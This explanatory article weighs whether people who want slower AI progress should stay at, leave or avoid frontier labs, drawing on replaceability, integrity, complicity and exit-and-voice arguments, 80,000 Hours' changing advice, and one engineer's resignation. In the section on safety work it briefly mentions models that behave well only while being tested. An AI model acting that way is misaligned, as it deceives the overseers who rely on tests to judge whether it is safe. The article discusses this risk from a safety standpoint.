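# Working on AI capabilities while calling for slower progress: staying, leaving, or turning to adaptation

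## The question and the moral arguments it rests on

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as frontier labs. Many people who work in them now say that AI is moving too fast, but they disagree about what this belief requires of them. Some resign, some stay and press for slower progress, some leave for organisations that test AI systems from outside or help write rules for them, and some turn to helping society adapt to the AI that already exists. Their dispute draws on a few older arguments that philosophers and economists developed with charity doctors, weapons chemists and failing schools in mind.

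Ruth, an imagined researcher, trains models at a frontier lab and is good at it. She thinks progress should slow because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a much more capable model will behave as its makers intend. Staying means speeding up the progress she wants slowed, but if she leaves, the lab will probably hire someone else. What she should do given her belief about the danger is a separate question from whether that belief is correct, and it remains open even among people who fully agree with her about the danger.

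### Who does what, and what a slowdown would ask of them

Ruth's answer may depend on her job. Pretraining staff run the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. They choose the data, the model's design and the size of the run. Other teams then train the model further, using human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, until it follows instructions, writes usable code or operates other software. Infrastructure engineers obtain the chips, keep huge numbers of them working together, and write software that gets more computation from each one. These groups all do capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more able, cheaper or faster. Safety staff try to make the systems behave as intended, or to detect when they don't. Policy staff write the lab's rules on use and deal with governments.

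Safety work and capabilities work overlap. Researchers who wanted models to do what people meant contributed a good deal to training on human ratings, which also made chatbots worth paying for. When a model passes a safety test, the result helps the lab release it.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which frontier models become more capable, and a pause reduces that pace to zero. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) wrote that a slowdown could include a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. For Ruth, the general drop would mean smaller or later training runs. With a shift, she would stay employed but study existing models instead of building the next one. A halt would end her present job, at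 least for a time, and the infrastructure engineers would buy fewer chips. Safety and policy staff would mostly carry on, probably with more to do.

A lab can also pause regardless of what its rivals do (a unilateral pause) or only if they pause too (a conditional pause). Ruth may want a conditional pause but think a unilateral one useless.

Grace's list of ways to slow AI progress begins with not devoting one's own career to it, an option she notes people worried about AI had often already considered. A less familiar item is organising researchers who fear their own work to stop together. She also records the objections that capabilities jobs teach people things they need for safety research, that worried people inside a company can push it towards safer choices, and that criticism of labs may mostly discourage the careful ones. She did not think these objections were strong enough to dismiss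 slowing down without much more thought.

### Replaceability

The first defence people raise is that someone else would do the job anyway. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) set out this idea carefully in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor in a poor country. If she turned the post down, the charity would hire someone slightly less good, who might save nine, so Sophie's work saves one extra life a week. On this view, the effect of taking a job is the difference between what you would do in it and what your replacement would do.

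MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds no more carbon dioxide than her replacement would have, and she can give much of her salary to good causes. He required that either she do no more harm than her replacement and leave nobody worse off, or the harm be an unintended side effect of a much larger good. He also ruled out what he called reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

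Suppose Ruth is in Sophie's place, and a year of her work brings the lab's next models forward by ten days, while a replacement's year would bring them forward by nine. Each year she stays then brings the models forward by one day. These numbers only illustrate what the answer depends on, as no lab publishes such figures.

How much Ruth adds by staying depends heavily on how scarce replacements are. Suppose the lab needs three months to fill her post and the new hire is worth six days a year. In the first year the lab gets three quarters of six, or 4.5 days, from the new hire, so Ruth's staying adds 5.5. If the lab cannot find anyone, she adds the full ten.

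Ruth might also slow progress by influencing the lab. Suppose she might persuade it to hold back a model for 90 days, and her replacement would never try. If she has a one-in-fifty chance of succeeding in any year, she adds an average of 1.8 days of delay per year. That more than offsets one day of acceleration but is far too little to offset 5.5 days.

| How the lab replaces Ruth | Days of acceleration her staying adds in a year | Yearly chance of winning a 90-day delay that would cancel this out |
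|---|---|---|
| At once, with someone worth 9 days | 1 | 1.1% |
| After three months, with someone worth 6 days a year | 5.5 | 6.1% |
| Not at all | 10 | 11.1% |

The main problem is the last column. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance of changing a company's mind from a 6% chance, and a person with a good salary and interesting work has a strong incentive to choose the higher figure. A 90-day delay at one lab also slows overall progress by less than 90 days if its rivals carry on.

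The calculation also leaves out the job that the replacement gives up. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that somebody else usually fills that job, and so on down a chain. Suppose Ruth's replacement comes from a rival lab, where he sped up progress by eight days a year, and the rival replaces him with a newcomer who speeds it up by five. Before Ruth left, the two posts produced 10 + 8 = 18 days of acceleration a year. Afterwards they produce 9 + 5 = 14, so her own lab has lost one day a year and the field as a whole has lost four. If the newcomer would otherwise have done safety research, though, her departure has also reduced the amount of safety research being done.

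80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Benjamin Todd helped to found, did much to spread the replaceability argument and later partly retreated from it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument shows only that your true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job does a lot of harm, even half of that harm is still a lot. Employers often struggle to hire, and the best candidate may be much better than the next one. The article also objects on moral grounds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is just about to do so. The organisation admitted that it had sometimes used an over-simple version of the argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and it apologised for taking so long to clear this up.

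Another problem with applying MacAskill's oil example to Ruth is that the lab chose her because she is better than the runner-up at exactly the work she thinks dangerous, whereas an unusually gifted petrochemical engineer may not cause any more emissions than an ordinary one. MacAskill's real-life model was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Ruth could copy that inefficiency only by doing her job badly on purpose and deceiving her colleagues, which would be a strange basis for influence. The replaceability defence is therefore weakest for the most talented capabilities researchers, and works better for people whose skills are common or whose main effect comes from how they use their money.

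### Integrity

All of this assumes that the right way to judge a job is to compare outcomes. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted this, and in *Against Utilitarianism* he told a story that could almost be about an AI lab. George has just finished a chemistry doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare and says no. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will push the research harder.

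A utilitarian believes the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, and so says that George should take the job and that the answer is obvious. Williams questioned both claims. He argued that the utilitarian ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

Judged by outcomes, the story strongly favours accepting the job. Sophie's replacement was only a little worse at doing good, whereas George's would be better than him at doing harm, so George would slow the research by accepting. If Williams is right that George still has a serious reason to refuse, then Ruth cannot dispose of that reason by showing that a keener person would take her job if she left.

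MacAskill granted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, but replied that many people are unlike him. Some have no deep commitment against the work in question, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies because they damage the climate, but if she could do more for the climate by working for one and giving away her pay, her deeper commitment favours taking the job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill saw as integrity of a high order. *Against commitment*, a later essay on the same dispute, goes further by accepting that a utilitarian cannot be committed to projects in the way Williams described and concluding that people should give up such commitment, partly because it risks alienating them from one another.

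How much of this applies to Ruth depends on what she is committed to. If she cares above all that AI arrives safely, whoever builds it, MacAskill's reply applies and she must again weigh the consequences of staying and leaving. His reply does not apply if she cares about not building dangerous AI herself. George had not yet taken the weapons job, but Ruth may have already built her life around AI research. An argument that protects the projects people live by could then support her staying as easily as her leaving.

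Williams also set aside the effect of George's example on other people, because he thought the decision was too private to have one. A resignation from a frontier lab will not always be so private, and the example it sets matters a good deal when the researcher is well known.

### Complicity

Philosophers use "complicity" to mean moral responsibility for a wrong that someone contributes to without being the main wrongdoer. They disagree about whether the contribution has to make a difference.

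According to Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, the central principle of Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* is that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong must answer for the whole of it, "independently of the actual difference I make". One of Kutz's examples is the bombing of Dresden. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on the book, describes how an airman whose part did not change the number of dead would still have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm. On this view, he should feel regret and examine his own conduct, and perhaps actively support peace with Germany after the war.

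Two more of Kutz's examples are closer to Ruth's situation. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on a technology with likely military uses, funded by the US Defense Department. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there can't be understood apart from the larger project. A researcher who says that she only cleans the training data is in much the same position. On this account, the fact that the lab could quickly replace her does not excuse her.

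Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, since some people are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension. Her test is instead whether the person's description of the work as harmless, or even proper, is consistent with the aims and rules of the organisation that the role depends on. A safety researcher might pass, but it is harder to see how the head of pretraining could describe the post as a way of slowing AI down.

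Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin do require at least a potential causal link for complicity. Their short summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), distinguishes complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who carry out a wrong jointly are more than complicit, because each is a full author of it, while people whose involvement has no causal effect are less than complicit. If training a certain model is wrong, then the executives who order it are principals rather than accomplices, and so perhaps are the researchers who plan it with them.

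For everyone else there is a formula with four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for the contributory act, how much that act contributes, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The philosopher Gillian Brock quotes these factors in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (2016) and applies the formula to shoppers who buy goods from sweatshops. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, lists what goes into each factor.

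Someone bears more responsibility the more freely she acts and the better she understands her contribution, and more still if she knows that the main act is wrong. All three factors count against Ruth, who could find other work within weeks and has told people that what she does is dangerous. A colleague who has never thought about the matter may be less to blame, although Lepora and Goodin also count what a person should have known. Objecting lowers Ruth's score on shared purpose, but even a score of zero there would not clear her of blame.

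Contribution depends on how close the act is to the wrong, when the act occurs, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the contributor helped to plan the wrong, and how far she responds to the people in charge. It also depends on what Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, call centrality, which is the share of all the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which this person's act is necessary. If Ruth's work is essential in only 2% of the weighted paths to a dangerous model, her centrality is 0.02. Replaceability enters through centrality, as one factor among several. It lowers her share of the blame but does not remove it, and Katz argues that a person can contribute causally even to a harm that would have happened anyway.

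A small contribution does not guarantee a small share of blame either. Lepora and Goodin discuss a postman who delivers mail for the Nazis. His contribution is slight, but it has to be multiplied by the badness of the Holocaust, so his blame may be large. Lab staff who say that AI could kill everyone are committed to the same calculation, though in their case the harm is a risk, so they would also have to multiply by its probability.

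Both accounts assume that somebody is doing wrong, and a defender of the labs should challenge that assumption. If having a careful lab at the front makes a catastrophe less likely than having only reckless ones there, there may be no wrong for Ruth to be complicit in. But there is a wrong if the lab is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Even if Ruth is complicit, that doesn't settle what she should do. Brock stresses that taking part in a wrong can still be the best option available, as it arguably was for Schindler. So Ruth might be right to stay and still owe something for it.

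### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman asked the more practical question of what makes an organisation recover when it gets worse. His book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* gave two responses the names they still have: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is trying to change the organisation from within. He argued that loyalty holds people back from leaving and so gives voice time to work. In the preface, he lists among his subjects the "unhappy" top officials who failed to resign over Vietnam.

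Hirschman saw that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (pressing for change from within). When a public school declines, some parents move their children to private schools. Fewer parents are then left to press the school to improve, so it declines further, and its officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. The same could happen at an AI lab. If the most worried tenth of the staff resign, those who remain are less worried on average, and whoever wants to ship can more easily win the next argument over a release date.

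A threat to leave is different because it gives the organisation a reason to listen while the person is still there. The strength of that reason depends on how much progress the lab would lose if Ruth left, which is roughly the difference between her work and her replacement's, shown in the middle column of the table above. The loss is one day of progress if the lab can replace her at once and ten days if it cannot replace her at all.

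People who stay often say both that they are replaceable, so their work does little harm, and that they have influence, so their presence does good. These claims conflict insofar as the influence comes from being hard to replace. For both to be true, the influence has to come from something else, such as the chief executive's trust or acting as a group. A lab might replace twenty people one at a time without much trouble but be in serious difficulty if all twenty left in the same week.

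The threat must also be credible. Ruth needs a demand the lab can meet and a point at which she would actually leave. Savings and another job offer help, but unvested shares weaken her threat. If everyone knows she will stay whatever happens, she can only use persuasion, which may still be worth something. Writing about lucrative careers in general, MacAskill also raised the risk that people pick up their colleagues' values. The point at which Ruth would leave may therefore shift a little each year without her noticing.

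The best-known scientist to quit on moral grounds is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in 1944 because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. In March of that year, by his own telling, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided to leave when he learned, late in 1944, that Germany had no large bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that colleagues who had shared his motive stayed on out of scientific curiosity, to shorten the war with Japan, or for fear of harming their careers. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons, and notes that security officials let him go on condition that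 he told nobody why. The project continued, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. His biographer Andrew Brown writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's later account, though no less noble. Any influence Rotblat had came afterwards. He turned to medical physics, signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto against nuclear weapons, and spent decades on the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, but because he had agreed to keep his reasons secret, it is poor evidence about what a public resignation would have done.

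### Harm, hypocrisy and credibility

Critics of someone like Ruth tend to argue all at once that her work is harmful, that she is a hypocrite, and that nobody should believe her warnings, but each of these charges can be true while the others are false.

Whether Ruth's work does harm depends on its effects and on how much weight one gives to replaceability, integrity and complicity, not on her opinions. An infrastructure engineer who has never mentioned risk may speed up AI more than she does, even though he isn't a hypocrite and has issued no warnings for anyone to doubt.

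Hypocrisy is a mismatch between what someone demands of others and what she does herself, so it depends on exactly what she demands. A fisherman who campaigns for a catch limit can keep fishing without hypocrisy until the limit takes effect, because he is asking for a rule that binds every boat and is willing to obey it. Ruth is in the same position if she calls for a conditional pause. But if she says that nobody should be building these systems at all and then goes on building one, she is a hypocrite, even if her staying does some good.

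Ruth's job affects her credibility because listeners treat it as evidence of what she believes. They reason that a person who truly feared a catastrophe would not help bring it about, and some suspect that talk of terrifying power is a form of advertising. These are fair reasons to question her sincerity, but much weaker reasons to think she is wrong. Giving up a large salary would show that she means what she says without strengthening her technical case. Leaving would also cut her off from the lab's unreleased models and internal results, so her knowledge would soon go out of date.

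Resigning therefore answers the three charges to very different degrees. It immediately ends any hypocrisy. It reduces the harm only to the extent that the lab struggles to replace her. Its effect on her credibility depends on whether her audience doubted her honesty or her facts.

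## The advice of 80,000 Hours and its critics

People in Ruth's position can turn to 80,000 Hours for career advice. The organisation is named after the length of a working life, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year, and helps people spend those hours on problems that are big, neglected and solvable. It counted AI among these problems early, when few people in the field took the risks seriously. Its advice on whether to work at a frontier lab has become warier since 2023. Its fiercest critics think it should advise against such work altogether, but it has never done so.

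### What eleven experts said

In 2023 or a little earlier, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, knowing they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full, without names.

Grouping the experts' answers takes some judgement because they did not vote. Experts 1, 8 and 10 broadly favoured taking such jobs. Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 opposed it, at least by default. The other four thought it depended on the project, the precautions or the person.

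Supporters mostly wrote about skills and influence. Expert 1 thought that a junior employee would probably do more good through what she learned than harm through her small contribution to capabilities, but warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which teach little that a safety project needs. Expert 8 argued that safety researchers do much of their good by shaping how their colleagues think, so it helps to have them throughout the field. To estimate the harm, this expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field and speeds up a year of progress by about an hour and a half.

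The estimate is for an average researcher, and frontier labs don't hire average researchers. Expert 9 pointed out that a few top people account for a large share of progress. If Ruth brings models forward by ten days a year, her effect is more than 160 times that of the average researcher in Expert 8's estimate. The calculation may be roughly right for a student, but a head of pretraining can't rely on it.

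The main argument against capabilities work was that it leaves less time for safety research. Expert 3 imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it. If the world lasted only 5 years after such AI arrived, researchers could solve half the problem in that time, but they would need 10 years beforehand to solve the other half. Bringing the arrival date forward would leave less time for that earlier work. Expert 5, who saw no plan at all for surviving, objected most to publishing, because exciting results draw in more researchers, money and rivals.

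Several experts who were open to lab jobs still worried about how those jobs change people. Expert 4 would not have been surprised if someone had joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and come to think the risks were overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced her before she joined. This expert would take a junior job to build skills, but only while keeping in touch with friends who worry about AI, and would count on influencing the lab only from a very senior position.

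Expert 6 thought the word "capabilities" too crude to be much use and asked whether a project attacks a real bottleneck, such as the efficiency of training large models. Expert 11 cared most about whether the top few labs could deal with one another in good faith. This expert thought a capabilities job worth taking if you can honestly lower, by one percentage point, a lab's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it, while a tenth of a point might be too little. It is unclear how anyone would measure this, though the expert did say that people who can't judge such things should stay out of capabilities research.

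The split of three, four and four is almost no evidence of what experts in general believe. 80,000 Hours chose people partly for their range of views, which more or less guarantees disagreement, and half of them did not reply. Depending on the views of the eleven who didn't, the share against lab jobs could have been anywhere from 18% to 68%. Readers also can't tell which experts had a lab salary or shares. The survey does provide a good stock of reasons, and it is most informative where people who disagree about the jobs share a worry. Experts 3, 5 and 6 reached different conclusions about the jobs, but all thought it probably harmful to publish work that removes a bottleneck.

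### The review and its rewrite

80,000 Hours repeated several of these answers almost word for word in its June 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, and concluded that "it's complicated". It thought that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful", but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good.

One reader compared this to asking whether to join the Manhattan Project just after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10%. The review's author replied that it was unclear whether capabilities advances were good or bad overall, and that a careful leading lab might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. That reply depends on a careful lab existing. 80,000 Hours thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might each be one, but was "not really sure".

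Events at OpenAI then made it harder to leave the question open. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 several senior people quit its superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI much more capable than humans, and the company then dissolved the team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never delivered it. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

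80,000 Hours cited all of this when it rewrote the review in August 2024, under the title *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* Its verdict was still "it's complicated", but much of its advice had changed.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI | "Probably harmful" overall, though many junior roles are fine | A rule of thumb against any work with this as "a primary effect", with exceptions |
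| Jobs to avoid unless you trust the lab | Making large training runs more efficient, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | The "vast majority" of jobs, including sales, design, HR and operations |
| Changing the lab from inside | One of three main advantages | A bonus, and probably not a big reason to join |
| OpenAI | "Reasonably inclined towards safety", like its two main rivals | A company whose leadership may not reliably put safety first |

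In 2023, 80,000 Hours considered only a few lab jobs harmful, but by 2024 it considered only a few useful. It still recommended safety research, information security, some governance work, and writing the procedures by which a lab decides whether a model is safe to release. It gave replaceability little consideration. It also quoted Expert 8's calculation and said it was wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical acts. The advice changed less for Ruth than for many of her colleagues. The 2023 version had already told people not to make large training runs more efficient unless they felt "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. The 2024 version extended that test to the lab's designers and recruiters, whom the earlier version had not mentioned.

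### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, whose listings reach people who may never read a long review. Readers had complained about the board. In September 2023, Yonatan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can), considered his own criticisms mostly resolved. But in February 2024, 80,000 Hours was still defending its decision to list some lab jobs outside safety, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers.

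That July, a month before the rewrite, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritise serious safety work. Raemon objected to sending people there in bulk through adverts that give them so little context, but had no objection to long articles that help people weigh a lab job, and accepted that a few people with unusual skill might do good at OpenAI.

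Conor Barnes, who managed the job board, had also lost confidence in OpenAI on safety, but replied that listing a job did not endorse the employer. The board had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Raemon then picked one of the remaining jobs, in alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), and guessed with 60% confidence that it was really capabilities work with some lip service to safety. To judge what such jobs involved, Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and would reconsider if the teams' published research didn't match.

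This is a weak check because it works only after people have taken the jobs, and OpenAI had just broken a public promise to its own safety researchers. Another commenter asked who could do valuable work at the world's most famous AI company but would need a job board to hear of it. Presumably hardly anyone would, but undecided readers also take a listing as a sign that somebody sensible thinks the job is worth doing, which is what the critics disliked. 80,000 Hours kept the listings and reworded its disclaimers.

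### Stop, quit, don't join

Other critics wanted far more than the removal of one company's adverts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about AI, posted *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked anyone doing it directly and on purpose to stop. He thinks humanity should eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in all areas, but expects everyone to die if humanity builds it before understanding it.

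Soares exempted alignment researchers who sometimes speed up capabilities as a regrettable side effect. One reader objected that nobody likely to see the post would consider himself the villain, so the exemption excused everyone. Soares conceded that some people would present capabilities work as alignment, but he thought plenty of others were openly pushing the frontier and that it was worth asking them to stop. Ruth would find it hard to claim the exemption, since the purpose of pretraining is to make a more capable model. A job hunter asked about less obvious cases, such as building web pages for OpenAI. Another reader advised him to make products with existing models instead and to avoid even web and infrastructure work for a frontier company.

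By 2025 some writers on the two forums had dropped the exemption as well. They told engineers never to join a frontier lab, even for safety work, and told those already there to quit. They argued that labs adopt the safety research that helps them build and sell the next model, and neglect the hard problems. They also doubted the value of staying inside to raise the alarm, because labs keep their most sensitive information for senior people, a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may never be a single moment when the danger is obvious to outsiders. Nor did they think engineers needed to join a lab to learn, since anyone good enough to be hired by one can probably do good research somewhere else.

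Readers received the appeals to quit less favorably than the advice not to join. Some replied that anyone who quit would be replaced, and others preferred a strike or a union to individual resignations. Another complaint concerned tone, since people rarely respond well to being told that they secretly agree with you and are lying to themselves.

### The opposite complaint

In October 2023 a LessWrong post sarcastically titled *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argued against the critics. Its author objected to "individual withdrawal", in which worried people avoid AI jobs, refuse to publish alignment research, or drop promising ideas because these might speed up AI progress. The author did not oppose, in principle, government limits or an agreement between labs to pause together. MIRI, for instance, had kept most of its research private by default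 since 2018, and the post quotes a regretful remark that the institute had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that withdrawal leaves the labs to people who don't worry about AI, reduces the number of paid alignment jobs, and makes the people who build the models less likely to read alignment research. Withdrawal could also make a government pause harder to win. Politicians and journalists listen to warnings from leading AI researchers because those researchers advanced the field. If everyone who was worried had left years ago, the remaining experts would be telling governments that there was nothing to fear.

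The point about credibility is a good one, and the "don't join" camp has no easy answer to it. But it applies to people who become eminent, and most people who take a lab job won't. The author also called the time gained by withdrawal minor without estimating it, and assumed that careful people would probably build the first AGI with "utmost caution", which was optimistic then and looks more so now. One commenter agreed that the downsides were real but wanted people to decide case by case. A researcher who finds an idea that others will need to build AGI can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, and continue thinking about it in the meantime.

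### Does safety work inside a lab lower the risk?

If lab safety work mainly helps the lab to scale, moving to the safety team won't solve Ruth's problem. Safety work does sometimes speed up AI, and 80,000 Hours accepts that training on human ratings arguably did. In the discussion under Soares's request, someone asked for an example of a major advance that relied heavily on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The best answer was Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts. Its developers had cited interpretability research from Anthropic, though the citation doesn't show that they needed it. Another commenter suspected that safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 had given someone the idea for AutoGPT, an early program that let the model act on its own, but thought this had sped things up by a few weeks at most because others were already building similar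 programs.

The more serious charge is that safety work allows labs to continue when they would otherwise have to stop. Whether this is true depends on whether a lab would release a model without solving its safety problem. If the lab would hold the model back, solving the problem makes the release possible, and Expert 8 accepted that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous in this way. If the lab would release the model anyway, solving the problem just makes it safer. OpenAI lost much of its superalignment team in 2024, dissolved it, and kept building. That is only one company, but its example suggests that taking safety researchers away from a lab will not slow it down much.

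Commercial incentives probably matter as well. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, so a lab will pay to fix that whether or not its staff fear catastrophe, and the improved model will help fund the next one. Customers are much less likely to notice poor security, or a model that behaves well only while being tested. A worried researcher therefore has a better case for working on these problems than for making a chatbot follow instructions better. Some work serves both safety and sales, since an honest model is safer and easier to sell. One commenter suggested checking whether a technique raises general capability scores as well as safety scores. This would help people choose projects, but it wouldn't account for any boost a respected safety team gives to a lab's reputation and hiring.

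Defenders of lab work also argue that the stakes justify tiny improvements. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of making very powerful AI safe, and one researcher can raise that by 0.01 percentage points. Critics reply that her work also leaves outside researchers with less of the time they need. Suppose the outsiders would independently succeed with 80% probability, and that one success is enough. Her contribution then matters only in the 20% of cases where they fail, so it is worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. Any damage to the outsiders' chances matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so she does net harm if she lowers those chances by more than 0.002 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0025 points. If the outsiders have only a 10% chance, the threshold is over four times higher, at about 0.011 points, which makes her job easier to defend.

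Nobody knows these probabilities, which helps explain why the argument continues. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd traced much of the disagreement to how likely people think disaster is. Those who think alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who expect AI to arrive anyway and think humanity will probably survive are much keener on lab jobs. Todd found a world with no safety research scarier than one where that research speeds up AI progress a bit. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that partial victories also count, because the AI systems of several responsible companies could detect and counter rogue ones.

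The claim that safety work at labs mainly permits scaling looks too strong as a general rule, because it holds only if labs would stop scaling without that work. It is quite plausible for particular projects, but applicants can't tell which ones from a job title.

### Pressure as a job

In the same interview, Todd warned people to question their motives if they conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He thought that most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years there. He advised finding friends who will challenge your reasoning, and perhaps promising them in writing what you will do if certain things happen. This would at least make it harder for Ruth to move her leaving point a little every year.

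By then, 80,000 Hours was also urging people already inside the labs to act. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* told them they had rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gave the example of OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities had led to clarifications and commitments. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* lists a piece of 22 October 2026 in which Wiblin asked lab staff whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors) or to stop it from going badly. He said they should move immediately if it was not.

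Wiblin went further in an episode on 3 November, whose title called being "a pain in the ass" to AI companies, or inside them, "a real job now". He wanted staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out in public, while journalists, experts and campaigners applied pressure from outside. He thought events were moving too fast to wait for legislation. This was quite a change of emphasis from 2024, when 80,000 Hours had warned that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations would often make no difference and might backfire.

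Wiblin called the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it, but his recent examples are mixed. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would let only the Commerce Secretary seek a halt to dangerous training. The Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and any order would lapse after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts that overrode state law. As far as Wiblin could tell, Anthropic still would not let states halt training themselves, and he asked its employees to keep pushing. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings, and Wiblin thought the reasons it gave them were weak and probably a pretext. OpenAI later alleged a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and The Wall Street Journal linked the firings to an investigation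 into leaks. Whatever the real reason, other researchers are likely to consider the firings when deciding how loudly to object.

Wiblin thinks pressure works partly because companies fear that talented people will see them as the bad guys and go elsewhere. That fear can last only if some talented people do leave or refuse to join. So the critics who tell everyone to stay away give insiders some of their bargaining power, even though these critics think the insiders are wasting their time.

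## Robert O'Callahan: leaving because the work made AI faster

Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer in New Zealand, resigned from Google DeepMind on Friday 25 September 2026. He had improved the tools that engineers use to design chips and had never trained models there, so he was several steps further from a finished model than Ruth is.

O'Callahan had spent most of his career helping programmers find their mistakes. According to Financial Express, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, worked at IBM Research, and then moved to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. There he led development of rr, a debugger that records a program as it runs so programmers can replay the run exactly and step backwards through it. He later co-founded Pernosco, a company that builds on rr, and joined Google in 2022.

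### Ten months of deciding

O'Callahan (2025), in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, called his position awkward because he was a Christian who worked for Google DeepMind and believed that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. The threats he saw included mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. He considered resigning almost every day, but stayed because his work was "quite far removed from AI capability improvements" and would probably add to AI capacity only over a fairly long period. He thought the harm was slow and distant enough to tolerate while he tried to do some good from inside.

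On a three-week tour of DeepMind's offices, O'Callahan talked to colleagues about the dangers and urged people to push for strong regulation, or at least to weaken Google's resistance to it. He left a copy of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a reading area. He almost spoke to a senior DeepMind executive at a social event but, by his own account, was too much of a coward.

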